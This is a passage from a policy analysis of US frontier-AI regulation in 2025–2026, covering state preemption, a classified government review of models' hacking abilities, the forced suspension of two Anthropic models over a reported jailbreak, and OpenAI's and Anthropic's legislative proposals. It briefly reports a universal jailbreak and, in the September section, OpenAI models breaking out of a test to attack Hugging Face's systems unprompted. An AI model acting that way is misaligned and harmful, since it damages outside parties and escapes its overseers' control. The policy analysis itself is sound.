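Some of the duplication is avoidable without preemption. If Congress passed a law as strict as SB 315, Illinois would let companies comply with the federal law instead, and California and New York could do the same for incident reports. But Massachusetts could still demand more. Supporters of state authority can accept a federal minimum that states may exceed, but only a federal limit on state requirements would address the concern about one state setting terms for the whole country.

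### The federal attempts

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI regulations for ten years. Senate Republicans tied the moratorium to federal broadband money, and Ted Cruz negotiated a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. Blackburn then withdrew her support, arguing that Congress should not block state protections for children and artists before it had passed its own. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

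Opposition to preemption was narrower than the vote suggests. Cruz, the moratorium's main advocate in the Senate, voted to remove it once the deal had collapsed. Senators rejected a ban on state rules with almost no federal rules to replace them, so the vote is weaker evidence of how they would treat a bill that set a national safety standard.

President Trump tried again to override state AI laws on December 11, 2025, with an executive order that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) says the order directed federal agencies to challenge state laws that conflicted with that standard. The order gave the Commerce Department until March 11, 2026, to identify "onerous" state laws. It also told the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, which Attorney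 General Pam Bondi did on January 9, 2026.

The order does not itself cancel any state law. According to JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*, Commerce must first refer a law to the task force, the Justice Department must then sue, and a court must block the law. According to Mondaq, the task force could argue, among other things, that a state law interferes with interstate commerce or conflicts with existing federal law. Both arguments look difficult to use against the frontier laws. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected an interstate-commerce challenge to California's ban on pork from pigs kept in small pens, even though the ban mostly affected farms in other states. Congress has also not passed a statute on frontier models that SB 53 could conflict with.

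The order therefore also asked White House advisers to recommend legislation that would preempt state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy, with exceptions for some subjects such as child safety. In March 2026 the administration published a National AI Legislative Framework, which Barnes & Thornburg cite as part of the administration's broader stance against state AI regulation. The framework is a recommendation and is not binding unless Congress enacts it.

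In April, the Justice Department joined a lawsuit over a different kind of state law, Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which covers the use of AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's company xAI had filed the suit on April 9 to block the law. The department argued that the law violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because it requires companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcomes by race or sex, but exempts some discrimination meant to promote diversity. Proskauer described the intervention as apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the December order. The department did not immediately tell reporters whether the task force was behind the decision to join, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

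Even a complete win for the federal government in the Colorado case would have little effect on the frontier laws. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 contain no duty to prevent discrimination, so the government would need a different argument against them. SB 53 had been in force for almost four months when the government joined the Colorado case, and the government had apparently not asked a court to strike it down.

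## The June 2026 executive order and the forced withdrawal of two Anthropic models

President Trump was due to sign his order on AI security on May 21, 2026, and the White House had already invited leading AI executives (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). He called off the signing hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns (BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026). Trump said he did not want to do "anything that's going to get in the way of" the United States' lead in AI (Binary Breakaway, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, 2026).

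The main objection was that the order would make American companies less competitive. The draft proposed a 90-day government review, but the version Trump signed privately on June 2 allows at most 30 days, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. A 90-day review could take up most of the time between releases for a company that releases a new model every few months. BGR, a lobbying firm, thought some people would dislike even 30 days but called a voluntary framework a workable starting point. The rest of the draft seems to have changed little, since Lennett describes the two versions as nearly identical.

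### What the order asks of developers

Section 3 of the order required the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (part of Homeland Security) to set up a review process within 60 days. They had to consult several other agencies, including NIST, the parent of the testing office CAISI.

Their first task was to build a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack, and to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that decision after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and others. Under the order, agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Developers can't predict how their models will score on a secret test, so the order lets them ask the government whether a model still in development is covered.

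The benchmark measures only hacking, so the order would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon. Yet Amodei's 2023 testimony had centered on that danger, and the 2024 Senate bill would have covered it.

A developer that takes part gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. Under the order's wording, those 30 days come before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", who get early access of their own, although news reports usually describe them as the 30 days before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partners can have the model before the public does, so the public could wait much longer than a month. It also doesn't include instructions for officials who find something alarming.

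The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. The order gives no criteria for choosing them beyond promoting "secure innovation" and strengthening the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Under another section, agencies should help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Anthropic based Project Glasswing on the same reasoning.

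The order also created a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. The White House launched it on July 14 under the name GOLD EAGLE. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in the nonprofit's lawsuit seeking records, the clearinghouse relies on a 2015 law that protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats, and that protection lapsed for about six weeks in the fall of 2025.

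The last part of Section 3 says that nothing in it authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. This disclaimer applies only to that section. Section 5 preserves the authority that agencies already have under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one such authority ten days after Trump signed the order.

### The directive to Anthropic

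Anthropic received the department's letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, and had ninety minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy. The letter barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 without a license, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic said it had no way to block only foreign users at such short notice, so it turned both models off for everyone.

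The government was worried about a jailbreak. A US company had told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards, according to public reporting cited in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The method reportedly gave access to the models' full hacking abilities, including finding unknown flaws in software and writing code to exploit them.

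Anthropic described a much less serious problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company said the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the technique was to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. In a demonstration Anthropic reviewed, this turned up a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same without a jailbreak.

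Since the government has not published its evidence, outsiders can't tell which account is right. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but its claim about GPT-5.5 was specific enough for competitors and security researchers to check. Its statement also supports the government's side by acknowledging that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible at present, and that someone will probably find a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of a model's hacking abilities. Anthropic planned to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive and to catch attackers through monitoring. This would not have reassured an official who thought even one success by a foreign intelligence service was unacceptable.

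Anthropic objected more broadly that if one narrow jailbreak justifies withdrawing a model used by hundreds of millions of people, developers could hardly release new models at all. Before the launch, the company had worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers, who spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards, but this cooperation did not protect it after the release.

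### Export law and access to a model

The letter relied on two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets Commerce require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

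Export law can reach people inside the United States because it treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country. But Commerce had never applied this idea to an AI model, and doing so raised three legal problems:

- The 2018 law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use something else. The letter did not identify what Fable and Mythos were necessary for.
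- People use these models over the internet, without receiving a copy. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had said that remote access to cloud software is not an export. A bill pending in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give it power over remote access, which suggests that the department lacked that power in June.
- The rule on military intelligence applies to particular countries, but the letter covered foreign nationals from everywhere, including close allies.

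Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities provided a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence. It is in doubt whether that concern justified a worldwide restriction. The department could have used its list of controlled items instead, but the Harvard Law Review considers that route unlikely because a category for model weights was part of a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration rescinded in May 2025.

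Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce has since withdrawn the letter, so the court may never rule on that question, and without a ruling the department could issue a similar letter again.

### How the models came back

The Commerce Department relaxed the restriction on June 26, two weeks after imposing it. Secretary Howard Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 and Anthropic's foreign employees work with it again. Anthropic described the partners as American organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Mayer Brown says the exemption left out Fable 5, while the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, says it covered both models.

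On June 30 Lutnick withdrew all the controls, citing his department's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented by" the two models (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic said in a notice reproduced by Willison (2026) that it would start restoring access on July 1. The America First Policy Institute attributes the decision to progress on safeguards. Without knowing which safeguards changed, other developers can't learn from the episode how to avoid a similar letter.

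Some critics thought the government was punishing Anthropic. The company had tried to limit how the military could use Claude, and in February the Department of War designated it a supply chain risk. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that this dispute explains the directive better than fear of the model does. Just Security makes the narrower point that Commerce had not explained why it singled out Anthropic and could end the speculation by publishing its concerns. The government's treatment of OpenAI two weeks later is some evidence against retaliation, although OpenAI received a request rather than an order.

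### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to the public on June 26. After it showed the government the models' capabilities, officials asked it to begin with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with them. Altman announced the change as "bad news" and said the company was working toward general release as fast as it could, according to the Center for American Progress. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad launch.

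RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI said this kind of government access should not become the long-term default, but that complying was the best way to reach wider release. In a statement quoted by Mayer Brown, OpenAI called the limit a short-term step while it worked with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases".

No published document shows that officials threatened OpenAI. But the company made its decision two weeks after Commerce forced a competitor's models off the market in an evening, and on the same day Commerce first relaxed that restriction. OpenAI probably took these events into account.

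### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its August 1 deadline. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the administration would not reveal the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using them. An official acknowledged that the framework was unclassified but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", a remark that Axios reported and Protect Democracy quotes.

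Part of the framework leaked. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), citing people briefed on White House meetings, reported that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but does not clearly define either term. It excludes open-weight models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. This limits what the framework can achieve, because attackers could get a published model with strong hacking abilities without any review. Axios also reported that the framework requires high-security storage for models under review and detailed logs of who uses them.

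Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia are among the companies taking part, according to The Morning Dispatch's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that companies the White House did not invite to its briefings had no way to learn the rules, and that it was unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner.

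The Center for American Progress reports that several senators wrote to the administration in August asking for information about the framework. More than two dozen organizations from the left and right then sent a letter urging the White House to publish it, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026).

Protect Democracy filed a request under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. It asked for the framework's text, the names of participants, the terms of participation and the legal authority for the program, but not the classified benchmark. One of its arguments for speed was that developers release new models so often that several could pass through the process before a normal lawsuit ended.

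The government soon released 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The two sides reached an agreement in September that narrowed the request. On October 30 the government nevertheless refused to release any of the 30 documents it had found, which ran to 60 pages. Its index of those documents reveals more than the earlier release did. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes three kinds of record on it:

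- The framework itself is a seven-page document dated July 31.
- A draft of an executive order on AI security, dated May 24, is the record the government cites on the program's legal authority. It includes discussion between the National Cyber Director's office and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel.
- Another 28 records, dated June 25 to September 17, are mostly emails telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model. The government says it drew up these approvals from confidential customer lists that it had received for national security purposes.

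The government withheld the framework partly under an exemption for classified national security information. This appears to conflict with the official's statement in August that the framework was unclassified, unless someone classified all or part of it later, which the rules sometimes permit. For the partner emails, the government also cited confidential business information, a more ordinary reason because companies don't usually publish their customer lists. As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these grounds.

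Parts of the process could reasonably be kept secret, because a published hacking benchmark could show attackers which skills the government fears most, and a developer could train its model to score just below the threshold. Neither reason applies to how long a review takes, how a company becomes a trusted partner or which office makes the decision. Protect Democracy requested this kind of information.

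Semafor offers another explanation, that the government may not have much of a framework to hide yet. The document's seven-page length is consistent with this, but a short document can still give officials broad discretion, especially if it leaves its main terms undefined.

### What the companies asked the White House to change

The National Cyber Director's office sent a draft of the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the three companies submitted joint edits, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider. They asked to keep running A/B tests during development without government interference, and the White House agreed, according to Politico, as cited in Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In an A/B test, a company gives different users different versions of a product and compares the results. Developers do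 this constantly, and reviewing each version separately would have been very slow. The concession may also create a loophole, because a test can put an unreviewed model in front of real users. It is not publicly known whether the framework limits the size of such tests.

OpenAI also asked for a process it could repeat with each release instead of negotiating each time. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It said the June directive did not meet that standard.

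They also had reason to care about which agency was in charge. The June order gives the decision on covered models to the NSA, an intelligence agency, and only a consulting role to NIST. Axios reported that the framework then spreads the review among various administration officials instead of giving it to one office. In the proposal it took to Congress in September, OpenAI asked for CAISI to have the central role.

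CAISI already had testing agreements with the leading developers and employed staff who had worked with their unreleased models. It also belongs to a standards agency that normally publishes its methods. The NSA knows far more about offensive hacking, so it is a sensible choice for judging that danger, but a less obvious one for biological weapons or loss of control. It also has a professional interest in hacking abilities as well as in defending against them. Meanwhile, The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) reports that officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments until the administration had put the executive order into effect.

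### Is this licensing in practice?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration has created a "de facto AI model licensing system" without saying so (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*, published in October by the legal site Lawfare). In an earlier article for the center, he concedes that no single step created such a system but argues that the steps together did. Officials set the standard, chose who got early access and decided when the public could have the model, and the export letter showed what could happen to a company that resisted.

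People with different politics reached the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, says in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the order was establishing involuntary preapproval from the start. After the limits on GPT-5.6, the journalist Timothy B. Lee reached a similar view in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026).

The administration maintains that the program is voluntary. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet on the order, presents it as a way to advance American AI and strengthen national cybersecurity. The order creates no penalty for developers that stay out and expressly disclaims licensing. On this view, the June letter was a separate response to a specific security threat, and Commerce withdrew it once the risk had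 fallen. The limits on GPT-5.6 lasted less than two weeks, and OpenAI agreed to them.

Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully require permits without a statute, and that courts would quickly block any attempt. That is probably right about a formal licensing requirement. But a court can act only if somebody sues, and a developer that needs the government's goodwill for its next release has good reason not to. Anthropic obeyed the letter while publicly objecting to it, and the known challenge came from one of its customers.

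The critics have the stronger argument about June and early July, when Anthropic and OpenAI in practice needed the government's permission to release their models. Anthropic could not offer Fable 5 to the public until Commerce withdrew its letter, and OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 until officials were satisfied. But Conner goes too far when he suggests that the administration was punishing companies for refusing its requests. Anthropic had cooperated with government testing before launch, and the framework did not yet exist when the letter arrived. The lesson for developers may be worse than the one he draws, because a company can do what officials ask and still be forced to withdraw its model.

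The evidence since July is more limited. The emails on the government's index show that officials were still approving trusted partners in mid-September, so the early-access stage continued after the GPT-5.6 episode. They don't show whether any developer needed approval for a public release, or whether officials ever refused one. The system excludes open-weight models, which make up a large part of the market. For the models it does cover, the system may now work more like blocking authority, under which a company can go ahead unless an official objects.

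This arrangement also lacks most of the safeguards that make licensing tolerable to companies. A licensing agency normally publishes its criteria, decides by a deadline and lets rejected applicants appeal. The Center for American Progress warns that without public rules, a president could delay one company's model while approving a competitor's, or give one political party early access before an election. There is no evidence that either has happened, but it would be hard for outsiders to find out because the partner names and the criteria are secret.

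## OpenAI's request for mandatory testing without a government veto

OpenAI published its plan for a federal AI law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), on June 2, the day Trump signed the executive order on voluntary government reviews. The plan would require the most capable models to undergo CAISI testing before public release. CAISI could recommend changes to a model but could not block its release, so a developer could still release a model that had done badly in testing.

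### What developers would have to do

OpenAI took most of its minimum requirements from the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Under a federal version, developers would have to:

- evaluate their models for severe risks, apply safeguards, and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable
- publish a safety framework and reports on how they test models and decide to release them, with redactions for security and trade secrets
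- hire an independent auditor every year, if they are large, to check that they follow the rules and their own framework
- report critical safety incidents involving deployed models, including unauthorized access to model weights
- protect unreleased weights against hackers and disloyal employees
- protect employees who report serious safety concerns from retaliation
- face penalties for breaking these rules and remain liable for severe harms

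The risks include hacking, loss of control, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also include misalignment, in which a model pursues a goal in ways its developers did not intend, and progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems drive the development of increasingly capable successors.

The incident rule is stricter than the state laws in one respect, because theft of a model's weights would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt. But OpenAI's version covers only deployed models, so a developer might not have to report an unreleased model that hacked an outside system during a test, as happened at OpenAI the following month.

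Many of the blueprint's terms are vague. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, which Khan (2026) wrote for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, marks up the blueprint and points out that OpenAI never defines "severe risk", although the rules on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all depend on it. Defining a reportable incident could also take years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure in 2022, and four years later officials still had not settled which incidents it covers.

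OpenAI doesn't say how large the penalties should be either. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* that million-dollar fines would be far too small and that even billion-dollar fines probably wouldn't be enough on their own. He wants the government to be able to force a company to comply.

### Reverse federalism, then preemption

Under OpenAI's "reverse federalism" plan, Congress would turn the common requirements of matching state laws into a national standard. The federal framework would then override state laws that regulate "the same frontier safety risks". States could still regulate other subjects, such as child protection and data centers' electricity use.

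The company has asked for preemption since at least March 2025, but at first it offered much less in return. In a submission to the White House that month, Lehane (2025) proposed a partnership in which companies would work with the government "on a purely voluntary and optional basis". Participating companies would get protection from liability and from state rules on frontier model security. He acknowledged in a footnote that overriding state laws would require an act of Congress.

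By February 2026 Lehane was promoting a second route, which he called harmonization. *AI raises the stakes for national security* (Lehane, 2026), a Fox News opinion article, proposed that the federal government set one standard for the most powerful systems while states handled consumer protection, civil rights, and AI in schools and workplaces. The third route, reverse federalism, gives states the largest role because their laws supply the content of the federal law. In July Lehane asked states to keep to three core elements in the meantime: a safety framework with published risk assessments, incident reporting, and independent audits.

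Within fifteen months, OpenAI went from proposing voluntary testing to proposing mandatory testing. It also went from seeking liability protection to opposing "blanket safe harbors", two months after backing an Illinois bill to limit developers' liability for disasters. The main request it kept was for preemption.

Khan worries about the order in which these parts would take effect. Congress can override state laws as soon as a statute passes, but CAISI would need years to develop tests for loss of control or recursive self-improvement and to certify qualified assessors. In the meantime, the country could have neither working state laws nor a working federal system. OpenAI partly addresses this by calling for preemption only with the federal framework "in place", but it doesn't specify whether that means enacted or operating. Congress could close the gap by keeping state laws in force until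 CAISI starts testing models under the new law.

Mowshowitz worries that federal officials might enforce the law selectively or not at all, and that states could no longer step in. If Congress never returned to the subject, the country would have given up state regulation of frontier risks in exchange for modest transparency rules. He still considers the blueprint a serious starting point and thinks a version with good details might be an acceptable deal.

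### A permanent testing agency

CAISI exists at the discretion of the administration. OpenAI wants Congress to establish it permanently by statute and give it more money. The blueprint gives no budget figure, but Khan reports that a draft of the Great American AI Act implied about $100 million a year. She thinks the main shortage would be expert staff, because AI companies pay far more than the government does, while testing a model takes much less computing power than training one.

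CAISI's director would report to the Secretary of Commerce or another senior Cabinet official. The agency could hire quickly under special rules like those Congress gave the office that runs the semiconductor subsidy program. It would also get access to classified computers, and other agencies would lend it specialists and share secret information about weapons and hacking.

Mowshowitz strongly supports giving this role to CAISI instead of the NSA. He quotes Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, who thinks mostly unclassified testing by a civilian agency is the way to keep testing from becoming a licensing system. Ball's point is plausible, since a company can challenge a test more easily if it knows what the test measures.

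### How the mandatory evaluation would work

OpenAI proposes that Congress require evaluations once CAISI has enough expertise and capacity, but does not say who would decide when it does. Developers would then have to submit any model above some capability threshold to CAISI before public release. CAISI would assess what the model can do, how well its safeguards work, and how much risk remains in the version users would get. It would then recommend ways to reduce the risk.

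OpenAI limits the agency's power at the next step by saying that CAISI's role is "not to approve or block deployments". The developer decides whether to release the model, and must publish the findings and its response to them. OpenAI doesn't say that the developer must publish these before the release, so the public might learn of a bad result only after the model is in use.

The law would also set a deadline for CAISI's review. If CAISI missed it because of a shortage of staff or hardware, "or other constraints", the developer could release the model without penalty. The blueprint doesn't specify how long CAISI would have or when that period would start. It also makes no exception for delays the developer caused, for example by giving CAISI access late.

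Companies have a good reason to want a deadline, because an agency that never finishes its review can block a product without rejecting it. But Khan objects that the busier CAISI was, the more deadlines it would miss and the more models would be released untested. She suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission, which would give CAISI a chance to finish without making companies wait indefinitely.

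Models change constantly after release, so CAISI would set thresholds for when a new version needs another evaluation. OpenAI wants these rules to allow iterative deployment, its practice of releasing models in steps and learning from how people use them.

A test before public release would miss models that a company uses only internally. OpenAI therefore also proposes periodic technical assessments by private organizations that CAISI has certified. Assessors would examine powerful internal models, security, monitoring, and progress toward recursive self-improvement, and would report to CAISI. These assessments would go beyond the annual audit, which checks compliance, and would cover a gap in the 2024 Senate bill. But few organizations can do this work today. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers and argues that government staff might be able to assess them sooner and more independently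 than a new industry of private assessors.

Federal agencies would also stop using frontier models that had not gone through a recognized evaluation. A developer that avoided testing could then lose government customers. As written, though, the rule requires only an evaluation, so a model that did badly would still qualify.

### Altman's lobbying against required approvals

Altman spent that week in Washington promoting the plan. OpenAI said in a June 3 statement that he would argue against proposals to require government approval before developers release new models (Rozen, 2026, *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals*). He would also ask Congress for more money for testing at the Commerce Department, and for more scientists there who specialize in cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security.

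He met House Speaker Mike Johnson, Senate Minority Leader Chuck Schumer and Senator Bernie Sanders, among others, according to Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*. He told Semafor that policymakers could reconcile Trump's voluntary order with OpenAI's proposal for mandatory review. After their meeting, Johnson spoke of a "light touch" framework.

OpenAI's blueprint would make testing compulsory, but the company opposed a requirement to pass the test. Altman had asked the Senate for such a requirement in 2023. The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* was only half right to describe the visit as an argument for keeping the government's reviews voluntary.

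OpenAI also had a financial reason to oppose approvals. Rozen notes that it was preparing to file confidentially for a stock market listing, and that federal requirements could cut profits if they slowed new models. Congress should expect OpenAI to prefer rules that leave release dates under its control, though this motive doesn't show that the company's arguments are wrong.

Some lawmakers thought it was already too late in the year to pass anything. Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, replied "It's June" when Semafor asked her whether Congress could pass a bill before 2027.

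### What changed by September

Two events over the summer affected OpenAI's position. In July, its models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. In August, a group of senators wrote to the administration that the models had compromised an outside network "without any instructions to take those actions" (Office of Senator Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). OpenAI then released a much stronger model, Astra, after a government review. Altman told Axios that the review was voluntary and added, "But we of course did it" (*Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026).

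On September 9, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, renewed the request for mandatory federal rules and added to it:

- Developers should have to monitor their models for misaligned behavior and show that effective safeguards are in place.
- If a model under development or evaluation gets past another organization's security without permission and materially accesses, alters or destroys its protected systems or confidential data, the developer should have to notify the affected parties promptly in writing.
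- Governments should establish shared safety standards for when and how AI development should slow or stop.

The notice requirement fills the gap in the June plan because it applies to unreleased models. It would have covered the attack on Hugging Face. But the notice goes to the victim, and OpenAI was still working out which other incidents companies should report to the federal government. OpenAI also set no fixed deadline, unlike the state laws on incident reports.

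The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026) lists mandatory alignment tests before deployment among the new requests. In his statement, Lehane described such a test as a step OpenAI had added to its own procedures before using Astra more widely inside the company, but he did not ask Congress to require it.

Lehane wanted Congress to act before it adjourned. He said OpenAI expected to support bills that "materially" raised safety standards even if it would have written them differently, which made the company more open to compromise than its June plan alone suggested. On September 15 he endorsed the independent audits in the House's FRONTIER Act. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* called this the company's first support for a federal mandate of that kind, although the June blueprint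 had already proposed annual audits.

OpenAI also endorsed four California bills, including some it had previously declined to support. Lehane attributed the change to the recent jump in AI capabilities. Two of the bills concern independent assessors and AI auditors. A third would require companion chatbots to have age checks and parental controls, and the fourth would require companies that make synthetic DNA to follow federal screening standards. The legislature had already passed all four, so the endorsements could not affect its votes.

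In the September statement, Lehane referred Congress back to the June blueprint for details and still did not propose giving CAISI the power to block a release. He also did not say who would enforce the shared standards for slowing or stopping development. OpenAI returned to that subject in November, when it proposed limits on AI capabilities.

Congress did not follow his timetable. After AI executives met Trump at the White House on September 29, Speaker Johnson promised "steady hands" but did not promise legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

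### Requests for computing power and electricity

OpenAI has asked the executive branch for more than a predictable review process. Its March 2025 submission also sought copyright rules that would let developers keep training on protected works, and an end to caps on how much computing power allied countries could buy. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the company sent the White House a letter in October 2025 that proposed a strategic reserve of the raw materials AI systems need and said the country should add 100 gigawatts of generating capacity every year. The letter also suggested direct funding for makers of transformers and other grid equipment, to cut waiting times from years to months.

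On May 26, 2026, a week before the blueprint, Lehane (2026) wrote to the four party leaders in Congress about the government's need for its own computing power, and asked Congress and the administration to meet it together. He proposed "strategic compute", a dedicated supply of chips, data centers, energy and operators that the government could use to run advanced models for national security. He compared it to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the government's emergency stock of oil.

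His example was Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Because the machine already existed, researchers there could run OpenAI's o3 model securely soon after it became available. Lehane argued that most agencies lack this capacity, and that building it takes much longer than the few months between model generations.

Oil keeps for decades, but AI chips become outdated within a few years, so the government would have to keep replacing them. Lehane called the supply "refreshable," which implies a recurring cost, but he did not estimate it. The proposal would help with safety testing, since CAISI needs secure computers to test models against classified threats. It would also give the government more capacity to run OpenAI's products.

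### Is a test without a veto enough?

The main objection to OpenAI's plan rests on four premises:

1. A frontier model could help cause a catastrophe that nobody can reverse, such as a pandemic from an engineered virus.
2. CAISI's evaluation could reveal this danger before the model's release.
3. The developer might release the model anyway, because it disagrees with CAISI or fears losing ground to a competitor.
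4. The consequences that remain, bad publicity and lawsuits, would neither stop the release nor undo the harm.

If these are all true, the plan gives nobody the power to prevent a disaster that the government's own tests had predicted. Khan thinks publicity and liability can work for most risks, but for catastrophes she calls them the weakest part of the design and says "mandatory" evaluation is closer to advice.

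OpenAI accepts that catastrophic risks exist, since it wrote its blueprint around them, but tests may not detect them reliably. There is no accepted way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, so CAISI might block a safe model or pass a dangerous one. This is a good reason not to let a single poor score block a release. The argument is much weaker when the evidence is clear, for example if testers showed that a model could guide an amateur through making a known pathogen.

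Most companies would probably hold a model back after such a finding. Lehane wrote in September that OpenAI would slow or stop work on systems it could not make safe, as its own safety framework requires. A published warning from CAISI would also frighten customers and give victims strong evidence in court. But a federal law has to cover the least careful developer as well, and a developer that sincerely believes the test is wrong won't expect to pay for any harm.

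Mowshowitz gives a different reason why the missing veto may matter less than it seems. He expects that if CAISI found something alarming enough, national security officials would act with or without specific authority, and the major developers would cooperate. The forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models and the limited release of GPT-5.6 in June support this view. Altman later said that OpenAI had made many changes during its talks with officials, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026).

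This weakens the claim that the government would be powerless, but it doesn't help OpenAI's case much, because a law that requires tests without giving the government a veto could still leave companies exposed to the kind of sudden order that Anthropic received.

OpenAI gives several reasons for leaving the decision with developers. It wants several sources of expertise instead of "a single institutional gatekeeper", and it warns against giving a new agency too many duties before the agency can perform them. In July Lehane added that delays could keep the best models from people who defend hospitals, power grids and other critical systems. Khan agrees that not placing a government censor between a company and its users has real value.

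These are good arguments against a broad licensing system, but they are less convincing against a narrow power to stop a release, with a high standard of evidence, a short deadline and a right of appeal. OpenAI's own principles also make it hard to rule out such a power. The company writes that decisions about the pace of AI should not be left to "any one lab", yet its plan would let each lab decide whether to release a model that the government considers dangerous.

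The comparison with car safety in Lehane's February article has the same problem. American carmakers do not need government approval for each new model, which fits OpenAI's position. But they must meet performance standards, and regulators can order a recall. OpenAI's plan sets no minimum level of safety and gives regulators no such power. Lehane also cited aviation and drug safety as examples of successful federal regulation, but in both fields the government must approve a new product before companies can sell it for general use.

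## Anthropic's request for legal power to block dangerous models

In its *Advanced AI Framework*, released on June 10, Anthropic (2026) asked Congress to let the government "block or deter" the deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. Dario Amodei argued for the proposal in an essay the same day. Eight days earlier, OpenAI had proposed mandatory tests without a government veto. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reported that Anthropic's ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. However, there was a precedent in Mitt Romney's 2024 bill, which would have let an official prohibit a release.

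### Why Anthropic wanted more than disclosure

Anthropic's position has changed more than once. Amodei asked the Senate for mandatory safety tests in 2023, and in March 2024 Anthropic still argued for "a third-party oversight and testing regime". But in 2025 it put its effort into laws that mainly require disclosure, such as California's SB 53.

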